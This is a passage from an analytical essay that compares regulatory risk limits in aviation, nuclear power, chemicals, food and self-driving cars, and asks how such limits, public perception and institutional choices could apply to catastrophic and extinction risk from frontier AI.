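| American worker breathing benzene | 1 part per million in air | 1 in 4,500 | High | Little | Low | Yes, paid | Many thousands | Often high | Fair |
| Neighbour of an American factory | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 | High | None | Medium | No | Thousands per site | Often high | Mostly models |
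| Person eating a food additive | Zero, if it causes cancer | Zero | Low | Some | Medium | Partly | Hundreds of millions | Low if substitutes exist | Mostly animal tests |
| Householder with radon | None, only advice | 1 in 10,000 at the advised level | Low | Yes | Low | Partly | Millions | Moderate per house | Fair |
| American driver | None | 1 in 9,300 (actual deaths) | Low | Partly | Low | Mostly | Hundreds of millions | High | Very good |
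| Passenger in a British self-driving car | As safe as a careful and competent driver | No number | Medium | None | High | Yes | Few so far | Unclear | Good for injuries, poor for deaths |
| Anyone, from frontier AI | None | None | Probably high | None | High | No | Everyone | Unknown | Very poor |

Leaving aside the ban on additives that cause cancer, the strictest of these limits is 2,000 times lower than the loosest. According to a TU Delft textbook, someone who ran a 1 in 1,000 risk every year of their life would lose about three years of life expectancy, compared with about a day for a 1 in a million risk.

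### Testing the explanations

Dread can't explain why the FAA is stricter with airliners than with small private planes, because people dread the two almost equally. In the survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber, commercial aviation scored 4.5 out of 7 for gut-level dread and general aviation 4.2, and people thought the two equally familiar. They wanted general aviation to be 2.2 to 2.5 times as safe, but would have accepted slightly more risk from airliners. A regulator who followed their wishes would have tightened the limits for small planes first. (Many of them had probably never flown in one, so their answers may be soft.)

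Legal wording doesn't explain the gap either. The phrase "extremely improbable" applies to both kinds of plane, but FAA guidance allows it to mean a higher probability for the smaller classes. An older rule in the same guidance is also more lenient for single-engine planes. If a probable failure would be hazardous, the manufacturer must prevent the hazard in a plane with several engines, but in a single-engine plane need only reduce it until further effort would significantly exceed the benefit. This is close to Britain's ALARP test.

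The remaining explanations are cost and past performance. The circular that introduced the four classes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1C* (1999), called the cost of terrain warnings and weather displays "prohibitive" for private flying. When the agency rewrote its small-plane rules in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), it raised the level of safety only for icing and loss of control, so the old accident record still shapes the limits.

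Comparing workers with neighbours is a better test of how much consent matters. Benzene causes the same leukaemia in both groups, yet a worker exposed at the American limit can face about 160 times the yearly risk of the most exposed neighbour. Consent and pay may explain some of this gap, but Britain's HSE sets its risk limit for workers only ten times higher than its limit for the public. If consent alone explained the gap, the two countries' ratios should be closer. Much of the American gap comes from differences in wording between the workplace and clean-air laws.

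Dutch engineers have tried to give consent a number. In a formula that TU Delft describes, the highest tolerable individual risk is β × 1/10,000 a year, where β depends on how voluntary the activity is and who benefits:

| Activity | β | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living where floods are possible | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
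| Living near a factory or gas station | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

The engineers took these values from accident statistics, so the values have the usual weakness of revealed preference. The top of the scale depends on which climbers one counts, since HSE's figure for rock climbing was 1 in 16,000 a year. Benefit also falls as consent falls, so β can't show which of the two matters. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, also considered cost. It suggested that politicians could look for cheaper measures or accept a greater risk where a protection level of 1 in a million was very expensive to guarantee. It also suggested that people accept voluntary risks more readily.

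Rocket launches are the clearest evidence that consent affects the limit. There is a limit on the risk to bystanders but none on the risk to tourists, even though both face the same explosion on the same day, so the hazard is equally new to both and engineers know equally little about it. NASA sets a limit for its own crews of a 1 in 270 chance of death per mission, which is about 3,700 times the bystander's limit for one launch. Consent isn't the only difference, because the tourist also gets the ride and Congress wanted to help the industry.

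Food additives and radon can both cause cancer, and neither seems to frighten people much. Food colouring had one of the lowest dread scores in the 2013 survey and shared the lowest score for perceived risk. Yet the law bans colourings that cause cancer and leaves radon mostly to householders. The immediate reason is that Congress wrote the Delaney Clause for additives and no equivalent for houses. That difference probably reflects the fact that a few companies would pay for a ban on a dye, while millions of householders would pay to reduce radon.

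People near reactors also aren't much better protected from cancer than people near ordinary factories, though they should be if dread set the limits. The NRC's goal is 1 in 500,000 a year, and EPA's usual limit is about 1 in 700,000. The EPA limit is stricter than a comparison of these figures shows, because it protects the most exposed neighbour instead of the average one and counts cancers that people survive.

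Countries also set different limits for the same hazard. France tolerates one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, a tenth of the American figure, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Dread is an unlikely explanation, because France gets most of its electricity from reactors and it would be odd if the French feared them more than Americans do. For accidents that kill many people, TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that the strictest and loosest regulators' F-N lines differ by a factor of more than 100.

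Dread influenced the slope of the Dutch F-N line. Elsewhere, it seems to have more effect on whether governments act than on where they set the limit. Germany closed its reactors without first finding that they had breached a limit. HSE acknowledges that when it decides whether a risk is unacceptable, wider public concern often matters far more than its limits on individual risk.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

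In the 2013 survey, people felt more dread about hazards they found harder to control (the correlation between control and dread was −0.70). Involuntary hazards tended to be newer (0.71). With the other qualities held constant, people also rated hazards about 16 points more beneficial for each point towards "involuntary". Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that societies may impose a risk on people because the activity is useful. If so, a limit that seems to depend on consent may actually depend on benefit.

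A dozen or so limits are too few to distinguish between seven explanations that overlap this much. The limits also aren't independent. HSE based its limit of 1 in 1,000 on dangerous British jobs, but Risktec, a risk consultancy, reports that hazardous industries around the world now generally regard the figure as applicable to them. So two countries with the same limit may have weighed the risk in the same way, or one may have copied the other.

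### Extinction under an individual limit

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety frameworks do not answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" and uses nuclear power as a precedent.

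Individual risk is the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that it kills a given person. Extinction kills everybody, so each person's risk equals the probability of extinction. HSE's limit for members of the public would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. The Dutch limit for people near hazardous sites would allow 1 in a million, and the NRC's goal for accidental deaths would allow 1 in 2 million.

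These limits are looser than they look. With 8 billion people at risk, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and about a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century. Even the NRC's figure allows an average of 4,000 deaths a year.

The limit under the NRC's rule also depends on which risk is used for comparison. The NRC uses 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in other accidents, but a limit for AI could instead be 0.1 per cent of the risk of extinction from other causes. If that extinction risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit would be 1 in 100 million a year, which is 50 times stricter than the NRC's.

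One Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. If the ten-year chance is exactly 10 per cent and the risk is the same each year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1 in 95. That is roughly 100 times HSE's limit and 20,000 times the NRC's. It also slightly exceeds the 1 in 100 that the Dutch formula allows for mountaineering, a voluntary risk.

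A former ExxonMobil engineer makes a similar comparison in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. The engineer estimates very roughly that the highest risk well-run refineries routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. The essay also recounts how Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, decided he would leave the project if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. A 10 per cent chance is about 33,000 times higher than that.

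The comparison with Compton is only partly fair, because physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and nobody can make a similar calculation for AI. The engineer also concedes that surveys of AI researchers usually ask about the total risk from the whole field, not the yearly risk from one project, and that the comparison ignores AI's benefits. It leaves out the future people who would never live, too, and counting them would make the limit stricter. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in safety research would cut it by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, both measures together would at best reduce it to 1 in 10,000, which is still above Compton's limit.

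### Extinction under a societal limit

Societal limits give far smaller numbers, because the tolerable chance falls as the death toll rises. On the British line, F = 0.01/N:

0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10^−12, or 1 in 800 billion a year

The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², divides by the number of deaths twice:

0.001 / (8,000,000,000)² = 1.6 × 10^−23, or about 1 in 6 × 10^22 a year

Rounded to the nearest power of ten, these are 1 in 10^12 and 1 in 10^23.

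Nobody designed the lines for such numbers. HSE meant its limit for major industrial sites, and the Dutch line also limits a single site. TU Delft reproduces the Dutch line's constant of 0.001 from a national limit by assuming 1,000 sites and a β of 0.03. With five AI companies instead of 1,000 chemical sites, the same calculation gives 0.2, which makes the line 200 times looser.

No evidence could show that a technology meets either limit. At the British limit of 1 in 800 billion a year, extinction would happen about once in 58 times the present age of the universe. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so if such an impact would kill everyone, the natural risk alone is 8,000 times the British limit. A calculated risk of 1 in 800 billion also means very little if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts have made a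 serious mistake.

The lines also count extinction as 8 billion deaths, which leaves out the loss of every later generation. HSE says a regulator might weigh the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations, but that there are no generally agreed values for such weights.

### An event that kills 1,000

An event with 1,000 deaths is much closer to what the lines were intended for. For such an event at a chemical plant, the British line allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year and the Dutch line allows 1 in a billion.

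Individual limits hardly restrict an event that kills 1,000 people if the victims could be anyone on Earth. Each person's chance of being killed is 1,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 8 million. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 800 of these events every year, and the NRC's would allow four. If all the victims came from one town of 10,000 people, each resident would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and HSE's limit would allow the event only once in 1,000 years. Individual limits therefore protect people well against a danger in a known place, but badly against one that could strike anywhere, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

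The table compares each limit with a 10 per cent chance over ten years:

| Rule | Extinction: highest yearly chance | 10% over ten years exceeds it by | 1,000 deaths worldwide: highest yearly rate | 10% over ten years exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times | 800 events | Within the limit |
| NRC goal for accidental deaths | 1 in 2 million | 20,000 times | 4 events | Within the limit |
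| British F-N line | 1 in 800 billion | 8 billion times | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| Dutch F-N line | 1 in 6 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^20 times | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million times |

A 10 per cent chance of extinction exceeds every limit in the table, so anyone who accepts that estimate doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters more at lower estimates. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is right at HSE's individual limit but 200 times the NRC's. For an event that kills 1,000 people, whether even a 10 per cent chance is tolerable depends on which limit is used.

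### The form of the rule

The form of the rule changes the answer for extinction far more than any psychological adjustment that regulators or researchers have proposed for an individual limit:

| Change | Makes the limit stricter by |
|---|---|
| Protecting the public instead of workers (HSE) | 10 times |
| Treating a risk as involuntary instead of voluntary (Starr) | 1,000 times |
| Moving from mountaineers to factory neighbours (Dutch β) | 10,000 times |
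| Replacing HSE's individual limit with the British F-N line | 80 million times |
| Replacing the British F-N line with the Dutch one | 80 billion times |

The factor of 80 million arises because HSE's individual limit, applied to the whole world, allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year, whereas the British line allows a single site with one possible accident an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Nobody has decided whether an AI model is more like a site or a danger that everyone shares.

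The last change in the table is arguably itself psychological, since the Dutch slope expresses an aversion to disasters. But the slope is much steeper than the aversion researchers have measured. In the British rail surveys, people's extra concern about large accidents corresponded to counting N deaths as about N^1.07. Applying that exponent to the British line from 50 deaths upwards would make the limit for extinction about four times stricter. The surveys concerned train crashes, so they are weak evidence about extinction, but they do not support a factor of 80 billion.

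The effect of consent depends on the formula too. The Dutch engineers also proposed a national limit on societal risk, in which the expected deaths per year plus three standard deviations must not exceed 100β. For a rare event that kills N people with a yearly chance of p, the standard deviation is about N√p and dwarfs the expected deaths, so the limit is roughly:

p = (100β / 3N)²

Extrapolated to 8 billion deaths, the formula gives a limit of about 1 in 6 × 10^20 for a risk that others impose and 1 in 6 trillion for one as voluntary as mountaineering. The change in β between these two cases raises the limit by a factor of 100 million, compared with 10,000 for the individual limit, because this formula squares β.

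The effect of a limit also depends on its units. If a regulator copied the airliner rule and allowed one deadly failure of a given kind per billion hours of operation, a company running a million copies of a model at once would reach a billion hours in six weeks. It could then expect about nine such failures a year without breaching the limit.

A rule that weighs costs against benefits would set no maximum chance of extinction, but it could still require expensive precautions. Cutting the yearly chance by 1 in a million would prevent 8,000 deaths a year on average. American agencies value each prevented death at $13 million, so the reduction would be worth about $100 billion a year, or over $4 billion if the regulator counts only Americans. It would be hard to show that any particular precaution cuts the chance by that much.

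## Whether AI limits should follow perceived or statistical risk

Regulators can save more lives for the same money by basing limits on statistical risk, but limits based on perceived risk can take account of other things people care about, such as whether anyone asked their permission. For self-driving cars, a regulator can get much of both benefits by correcting people's factual mistakes while respecting their values. That is harder for frontier AI, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe well enough to correct other people's estimates.

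### Spending equally on every life

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, complained that American agencies spend huge sums on tiny risks and neglect larger ones. One of his examples is a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat its dirt on 70 days a year without harm. Making it safe for 245 days a year cost another $9.3 million, although the site was a swamp where no children ate dirt or were likely to.

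Todd Zubler's review of the book (1994) cites another of Breyer's comparisons. An FAA rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion, or 42,000 times as much. Tengs and colleagues later found a similarly wide spread across hundreds of measures. Some rules cause more deaths than they prevent. Breyer described sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause two extra cancer deaths every year, because they gave cities a reason to burn the waste.

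Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which publicity frightens the public and Congress responds with strict laws. Because the science is uncertain, agencies have to rely on assumptions that look arbitrary, so the public trusts them less and demands still stricter laws. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across all the agencies.

The economist Kip Viscusi gives a more formal reason for spending the same amount per life saved across hazards. Suppose someone pays $300 a year for a home alarm that cuts their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, but turns down a car feature that would cut it by the same amount for $50. They are paying $30 million per life saved at home and refusing to pay $5 million on the road. By swapping the alarm for the car feature, they would be just as safe and save $250. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health,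 Safety, and Environmental Risks*, shows that a well-informed person who can adjust every choice freely will pay the same rate for each. If a regulation costs far more per life saved than people pay for their own safety, he takes this as a sign that the money could do more good elsewhere.

However, this result depends on Viscusi's simplifying assumption that a person is either healthy or dead, and that it makes no difference how they died or who put them at risk. Someone who would rather die in a car crash than of cancer, or who resents a risk more when a company imposes it, could reasonably pay more to avoid some deaths than others. Viscusi treats pollution as a separate problem because its victims have no contract with the polluter, so they can't demand higher pay or a lower price in return for the risk.

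### When fear itself does harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, which he calls probability neglect. He cites work by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who found that a typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, a typical person would pay $7 when the chance was 1 per cent and $10 when it was 99 per cent, which is less than one and a half times as much for a chance 99 times higher.

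Sunstein (2002) worries in *Probability Neglect* that when frightened voters ignore how likely a harm is and demand action, governments ignore it too. In the summer of 2001, heavy news coverage of shark attacks led to new regulations, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had become more common.

Fear can also kill people by leading them to choose a greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and air travel that October was 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many people died because they drove instead. Americans had been driving 0.9 per cent more than in the previous year before the attacks, and the increase rose to about 3 per cent over the next 12 months. At first it was largest on the rural motorways that people use for long trips. After those 12 months,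 the overall increase fell to 0.5 per cent.

Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with a baseline, which was the average for that month in 1996 to 2000 plus nine, because 2001 had been running slightly above average. In the year from October 2001, fatal crashes exceeded the baseline by 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

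The estimate is probably too high if it is meant to cover only the extra driving. There are about 36,000 fatal crashes in a normal year, so an extra 1,505 is an increase of about 4 per cent, but driving rose only about 2 percentage points faster than before the attacks. At the usual risk per mile, the extra driving would explain about half of the extra crashes. The rest could have come from long, tiring journeys by people who would normally have flown, or from something unrelated. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

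Avoiding a dreaded risk leads to more deaths only if people turn to something more dangerous. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid's trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, people used the Underground less and cycled more. Ayton, Murray and Hampton's *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* found 214 additional cyclist casualties over six months, a 15 per cent increase, but no detectable rise in car accidents. A strict limit on self-driving cars could also increase deaths, because it would leave people with human drivers. Kalra and Groves's simulations suggest that delaying self-driving cars could lead to many more deaths.

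### What death counts leave out

A regulator who counts only deaths would spend as much to protect a factory's well-paid workers as to protect neighbours who get nothing from the factory and never agreed to the danger. Many people would want to protect the neighbours first.

Slovic, a psychologist who studied how lay people judge risk, concluded in *Perception of risk* that public attitudes contain wisdom as well as error, and that experts and the public each have something to contribute. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, argued that people accept a risk only as part of an option, so the same risk can be reasonable when there is no alternative and unreasonable when a safer option costs little more. On this view, no single level of risk could be acceptable for every AI model, because a model that speeds up the search for medicines offers very different benefits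 from one that writes advertisements.

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that experts' estimates contain value judgements too, especially when there is little evidence. An assessor who is unsure may pass a dangerous product or condemn a safe one. The first mistake harms the public, while the second mostly harms the producer. She thought assessors should protect the public first, partly because the people at risk have seldom agreed to the risk and often can't get compensation afterwards.

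The philosopher Hansson (2013) asks whether a person's consent justifies exposing them to a risk, and what would make the distribution of risks fair. We can't require everyone's consent for every risk, because a single pedestrian could then keep all cars off the road. In earlier work, Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic may meet this condition, since drivers endanger each other but all of them get to travel. A factory may fail to meet it if it endangers one town for the profit of people elsewhere.

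These arguments justify spending more on some lives than on others, but not every difference in spending. British travellers put a premium of only 16 per cent on safety in the Underground after researchers corrected the averages, which is too small to explain a 42,000-fold gap between two American regulations. Breyer could therefore accept that consent and fairness matter and still call much of the spending wasteful.

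### Trust, and Kahan's reply to Sunstein

Another argument for listening to the public is that people may soon reject rules they don't trust. Sunstein describes Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. The local health department published controlled studies that showed little evidence of harm, but the numbers seemed to make residents more afraid, and the outcry helped produce a national law on waste sites. Public pressure can also loosen a rule, as when Congress blocked the unpopular ban on saccharin.

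Breyer agreed that trust matters, but he expected a competent and fair body of experts to earn it over time. He noted that Americans had great confidence in the armed forces, which are also insulated and run by professionals. The idea was unpopular with politicians, and at Breyer's 1994 confirmation hearing Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist".

Aviation gives Breyer some support. Few passengers have heard of the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, yet it has lasted for more than 40 years, presumably because they can see that airliners rarely crash. People will accept a limit they had no part in setting if the technology has a good record. A new technology doesn't have a record yet, so its regulators have to earn trust in some other way.

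In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed a plan close to Breyer's, in which insulated experts would use cost-benefit analysis. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues attacked it in a review, *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They argued that people's views about risk come largely from their ideas of a good society, much as Douglas and Wildavsky had claimed, so an official who dismisses those views as mistakes is overriding people's values. They wanted procedures that were rational but also respected people with different outlooks.

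A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), shows why giving people the facts may not be enough. Participants had to interpret a small table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying handguns, those people did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics, so skill with numbers made the two political sides disagree more.

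Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that this is still a failure of reasoning, caused partly by people picking up fears from those around them. He argued that officials must consider people's values but may ignore their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that experts' judgements also depend on their outlook, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss ordinary people's judgements. In *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, written for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan looks back at the debate and says that Sunstein's explanation has become the orthodox view among decision scientists.

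Kahan's side explains well why some disputes over risk last so long, but a false belief is still false even if someone's values led them to it. If people think a harmless chemical is deadly because they distrust the company that makes it, banning the chemical protects nobody. Their distrust may still be justified, and a regulator could respond to it by inspecting the company more often.

### Correcting the facts for a self-driving car

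Sunstein calls an official who responds only to real dangers a technocrat, and one who responds to public fears just because the public has them a populist. He thinks both approaches are too simple, so he separates people's values from their factual errors.

Suppose a city is about to admit self-driving taxis that have a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, which is roughly Waymo's record. Three residents who will never ride in one object to sharing the streets with them:

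| Resident | Believes the taxis have | Would accept | After learning the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Twice as many crashes as human drivers | Half as many | Accepts |
| Ben | Twice as many crashes as human drivers | A tenth as many | Still objects |
| Carla | A fifth as many crashes | Any reduction, but only after a local vote | Still objects |

Anna is wrong about the facts, so the city should show her the crash record and leave the limit alone. Ben has made the same mistake, but even after it is corrected, he wants extra protection because he gets nothing from the taxis. The city has to weigh that against the injuries the taxis would prevent. Carla knows the crash rate and objects to being put at risk without being asked. Since no crash rate would resolve that objection, the city could hold a vote, give residents a way to restrict the service, or guarantee compensation to anyone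 a taxi injures.

It can be hard to tell whether someone's risk limit reflects a factual mistake or a value. British people guess, on average, that there are about 11,400 deaths and serious injuries on the roads a year, but the true number is about 29,700. Someone who believes the lower number and wants self-driving cars to halve it is asking for no more than 5,700 casualties, which would make the cars more than five times as safe as human drivers. Learning the true number should lower their demand from five times as safe to twice as safe if they care about the ratio, but should not change it if they care about the number of casualties. A regulator can find out which they care about only by giving people the correct figure and asking them again.

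Information also works only if people believe it. Anna may believe a crash record from an insurers' institute but not the same record from the taxi company.

The taxi experiment with Korean students suggests that some fear may remain even among people who know and believe the facts. Sunstein counts such fear as a real harm, since it makes people miserable and keeps them away from useful things. If information doesn't help, he would allow cheap measures whose main purpose is reassurance. A large button that makes the taxi pull over might qualify, even if it prevented few crashes. But he warns that regulating a harmless activity can make people more afraid of it, because they may assume the government has found a danger.

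Sunstein would rely on cost-benefit analysis to correct people's errors. Erman and Möller report that the philosopher Andreas Christiansen examined this argument and found it inadequate. One difficulty is that analysts use people's wages and survey answers to estimate the value of preventing a death. If people misjudge the dangers of their jobs, or would pay almost as much to avoid a tiny risk as a large one, those mistakes end up in the analysis.

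### Frontier AI has no crash record

A city can use crash counts to correct someone who misjudges how dangerous a road is. Frontier AI has not caused any catastrophes to count, so a "statistical" estimate of the risk of one is expert judgement.

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 40, which is close to the pessimist's figure. Even if the regulator gives the optimist nine times as much weight, the average is about 1 in 200, or 50 times the optimist's estimate. The result depends mostly on how much weight the regulator gives the pessimist, and no data can settle that. Kahan and Slovic's point about experts also applies to AI researchers, who disagree about politics and the value of technology, and many of whom work for the companies whose models they are judging.

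Spending the same amount per life saved gives little guidance either. At the American value for preventing a death, halving a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of human extinction would be worth about $520 billion a year. Halving a 1 in 100 yearly chance would be worth $520 trillion, more than four times what the world produces in a year. Viscusi warns that the amount people will pay per life saved falls as the reduction in risk gets larger, so a value based on small risks at work can't simply be scaled up to human extinction.

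Sunstein makes an exception for cases like this. When nobody can assign probabilities at all, he thinks it reasonable to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But this principle can't settle whether to ban an AI model that might cause extinction, because a ban could also end in extinction, if a less careful developer abroad built the model instead, or if a pandemic struck that better AI could have stopped. It also leaves out what little we do know about probabilities, such as that a wave of AI-written ransomware is much more likely than extinction.

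A more useful approach is to ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, a loss American agencies would value at $13 trillion, and a precaution would halve its yearly chance. If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance without it is above 1 in 6,500. If it costs $100 billion a year, that chance must be above 1 in 65. Experts who disagree widely about the probability may still agree that it is above 1 in 6,500, so a regulator could require the $1 billion precaution without settling their argument, though the $100 billion one would remain in dispute.

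Ziosi and colleagues describe a more elaborate method called robust decision making, which planners use for climate change. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. The method is largely untested for frontier AI. Somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, so a regulator would have to publish that list and defend it.

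Public fear is a poor substitute for the missing data. Hoes and Gilardi found that people worry more about AI's present harms than about extinction. That may be reasonable, since those harms are already happening, but a limit based only on people's worries would do little about rare disasters.

People also tend to become afraid of a hazard only after it has caused harm. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. AI limits that followed the same pattern would be loosest just before the first disaster and tightest just after it. Society could learn this way from a bad cyberattack, but not from a disaster that caused extinction.

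Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* suggests overcoming neglect of a risk by helping people picture the disaster, which makes them more likely to protect themselves. Sunstein thinks an accountable government may use frightening images to warn people about a serious risk. Officials can show that smoking is a serious risk before they use such images, but the seriousness of the extinction risk from AI is disputed, so frightening images of it could be an honest warning or an exaggeration.

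People's values can help set AI limits even when the probabilities are unknown. Experts have no special authority on whether people who gain nothing from AI deserve extra protection, or whether an irreversible disaster is worse than one that kills as many people but allows recovery, and people can answer both questions without knowing the chance of a catastrophe.

### Who should set the limit

AI developers now mostly set their own limits. They know their models best and can change a threshold quickly when a test turns out to be flawed, but they also profit from releasing the models. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the limits. They also think stated risk limits should play a larger part in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable.

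Breyer supported expert regulators partly because he thought they would make democratic oversight easier. If one body applied published criteria, Congress and the public could examine a few clear choices instead of thousands of scattered decisions. Zubler agreed that such a body could do some good, but feared it would take over choices people could make for themselves. He preferred to give patients and workers good information and let them decide. His objection is weaker for frontier AI because individuals cannot opt out of risks such as an engineered pandemic.

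An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how many lives a benefit is worth. But legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes, as the long life of the Delaney Clause shows. A law on AI could avoid this problem by stating who deserves protection and how strong that protection should be, and leaving the numerical limit to a regulator.

Ziosi and colleagues also cite two 2025 proposals to involve the public directly, one for public input on what level of AI risk is acceptable and one for panels of different interested groups. The same year, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held a discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris with people from AI companies, civil society, and the nuclear and aviation industries. Their account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2025), calls for governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to keep working on thresholds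 together. Participants acknowledged that any threshold involves value judgements, which a precise-looking number can hide. Some thought AI too new for limits like those in aviation, but others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

A citizens' panel would suit the questions about values, because its members could hear from experts who disagree and would have time to think. It would be a poor way to estimate the chance of a cyberattack. Organisers can influence a panel's conclusions, as they probably did in the British workshops on self-driving cars. A panel on AI would therefore need organisers with no stake in the result and speakers who include both critics and developers of AI.

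These bodies could share the work. A panel could advise on values, a legislature could turn that advice into law, and a regulator could set the limits and publish the range of expert estimates behind them. Developers would have to provide the evidence the regulator uses. The main difficulty is speed. The NRC took seven years after the Three Mile Island accident to finalize its safety goals, while AI companies now release new models every few weeks. But people's views on consent and fairness probably don't change with every release, so the law could stay the same while the regulator updated its estimates.

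National institutions also can't get consent from most of the people at risk. If an American regulator tolerated a small chance of human extinction, about 96 per cent of the people exposed to it would live in other countries. By Hansson's test, exposing them could be fair only if they shared in AI's benefits, which a limit on risk can't guarantee.
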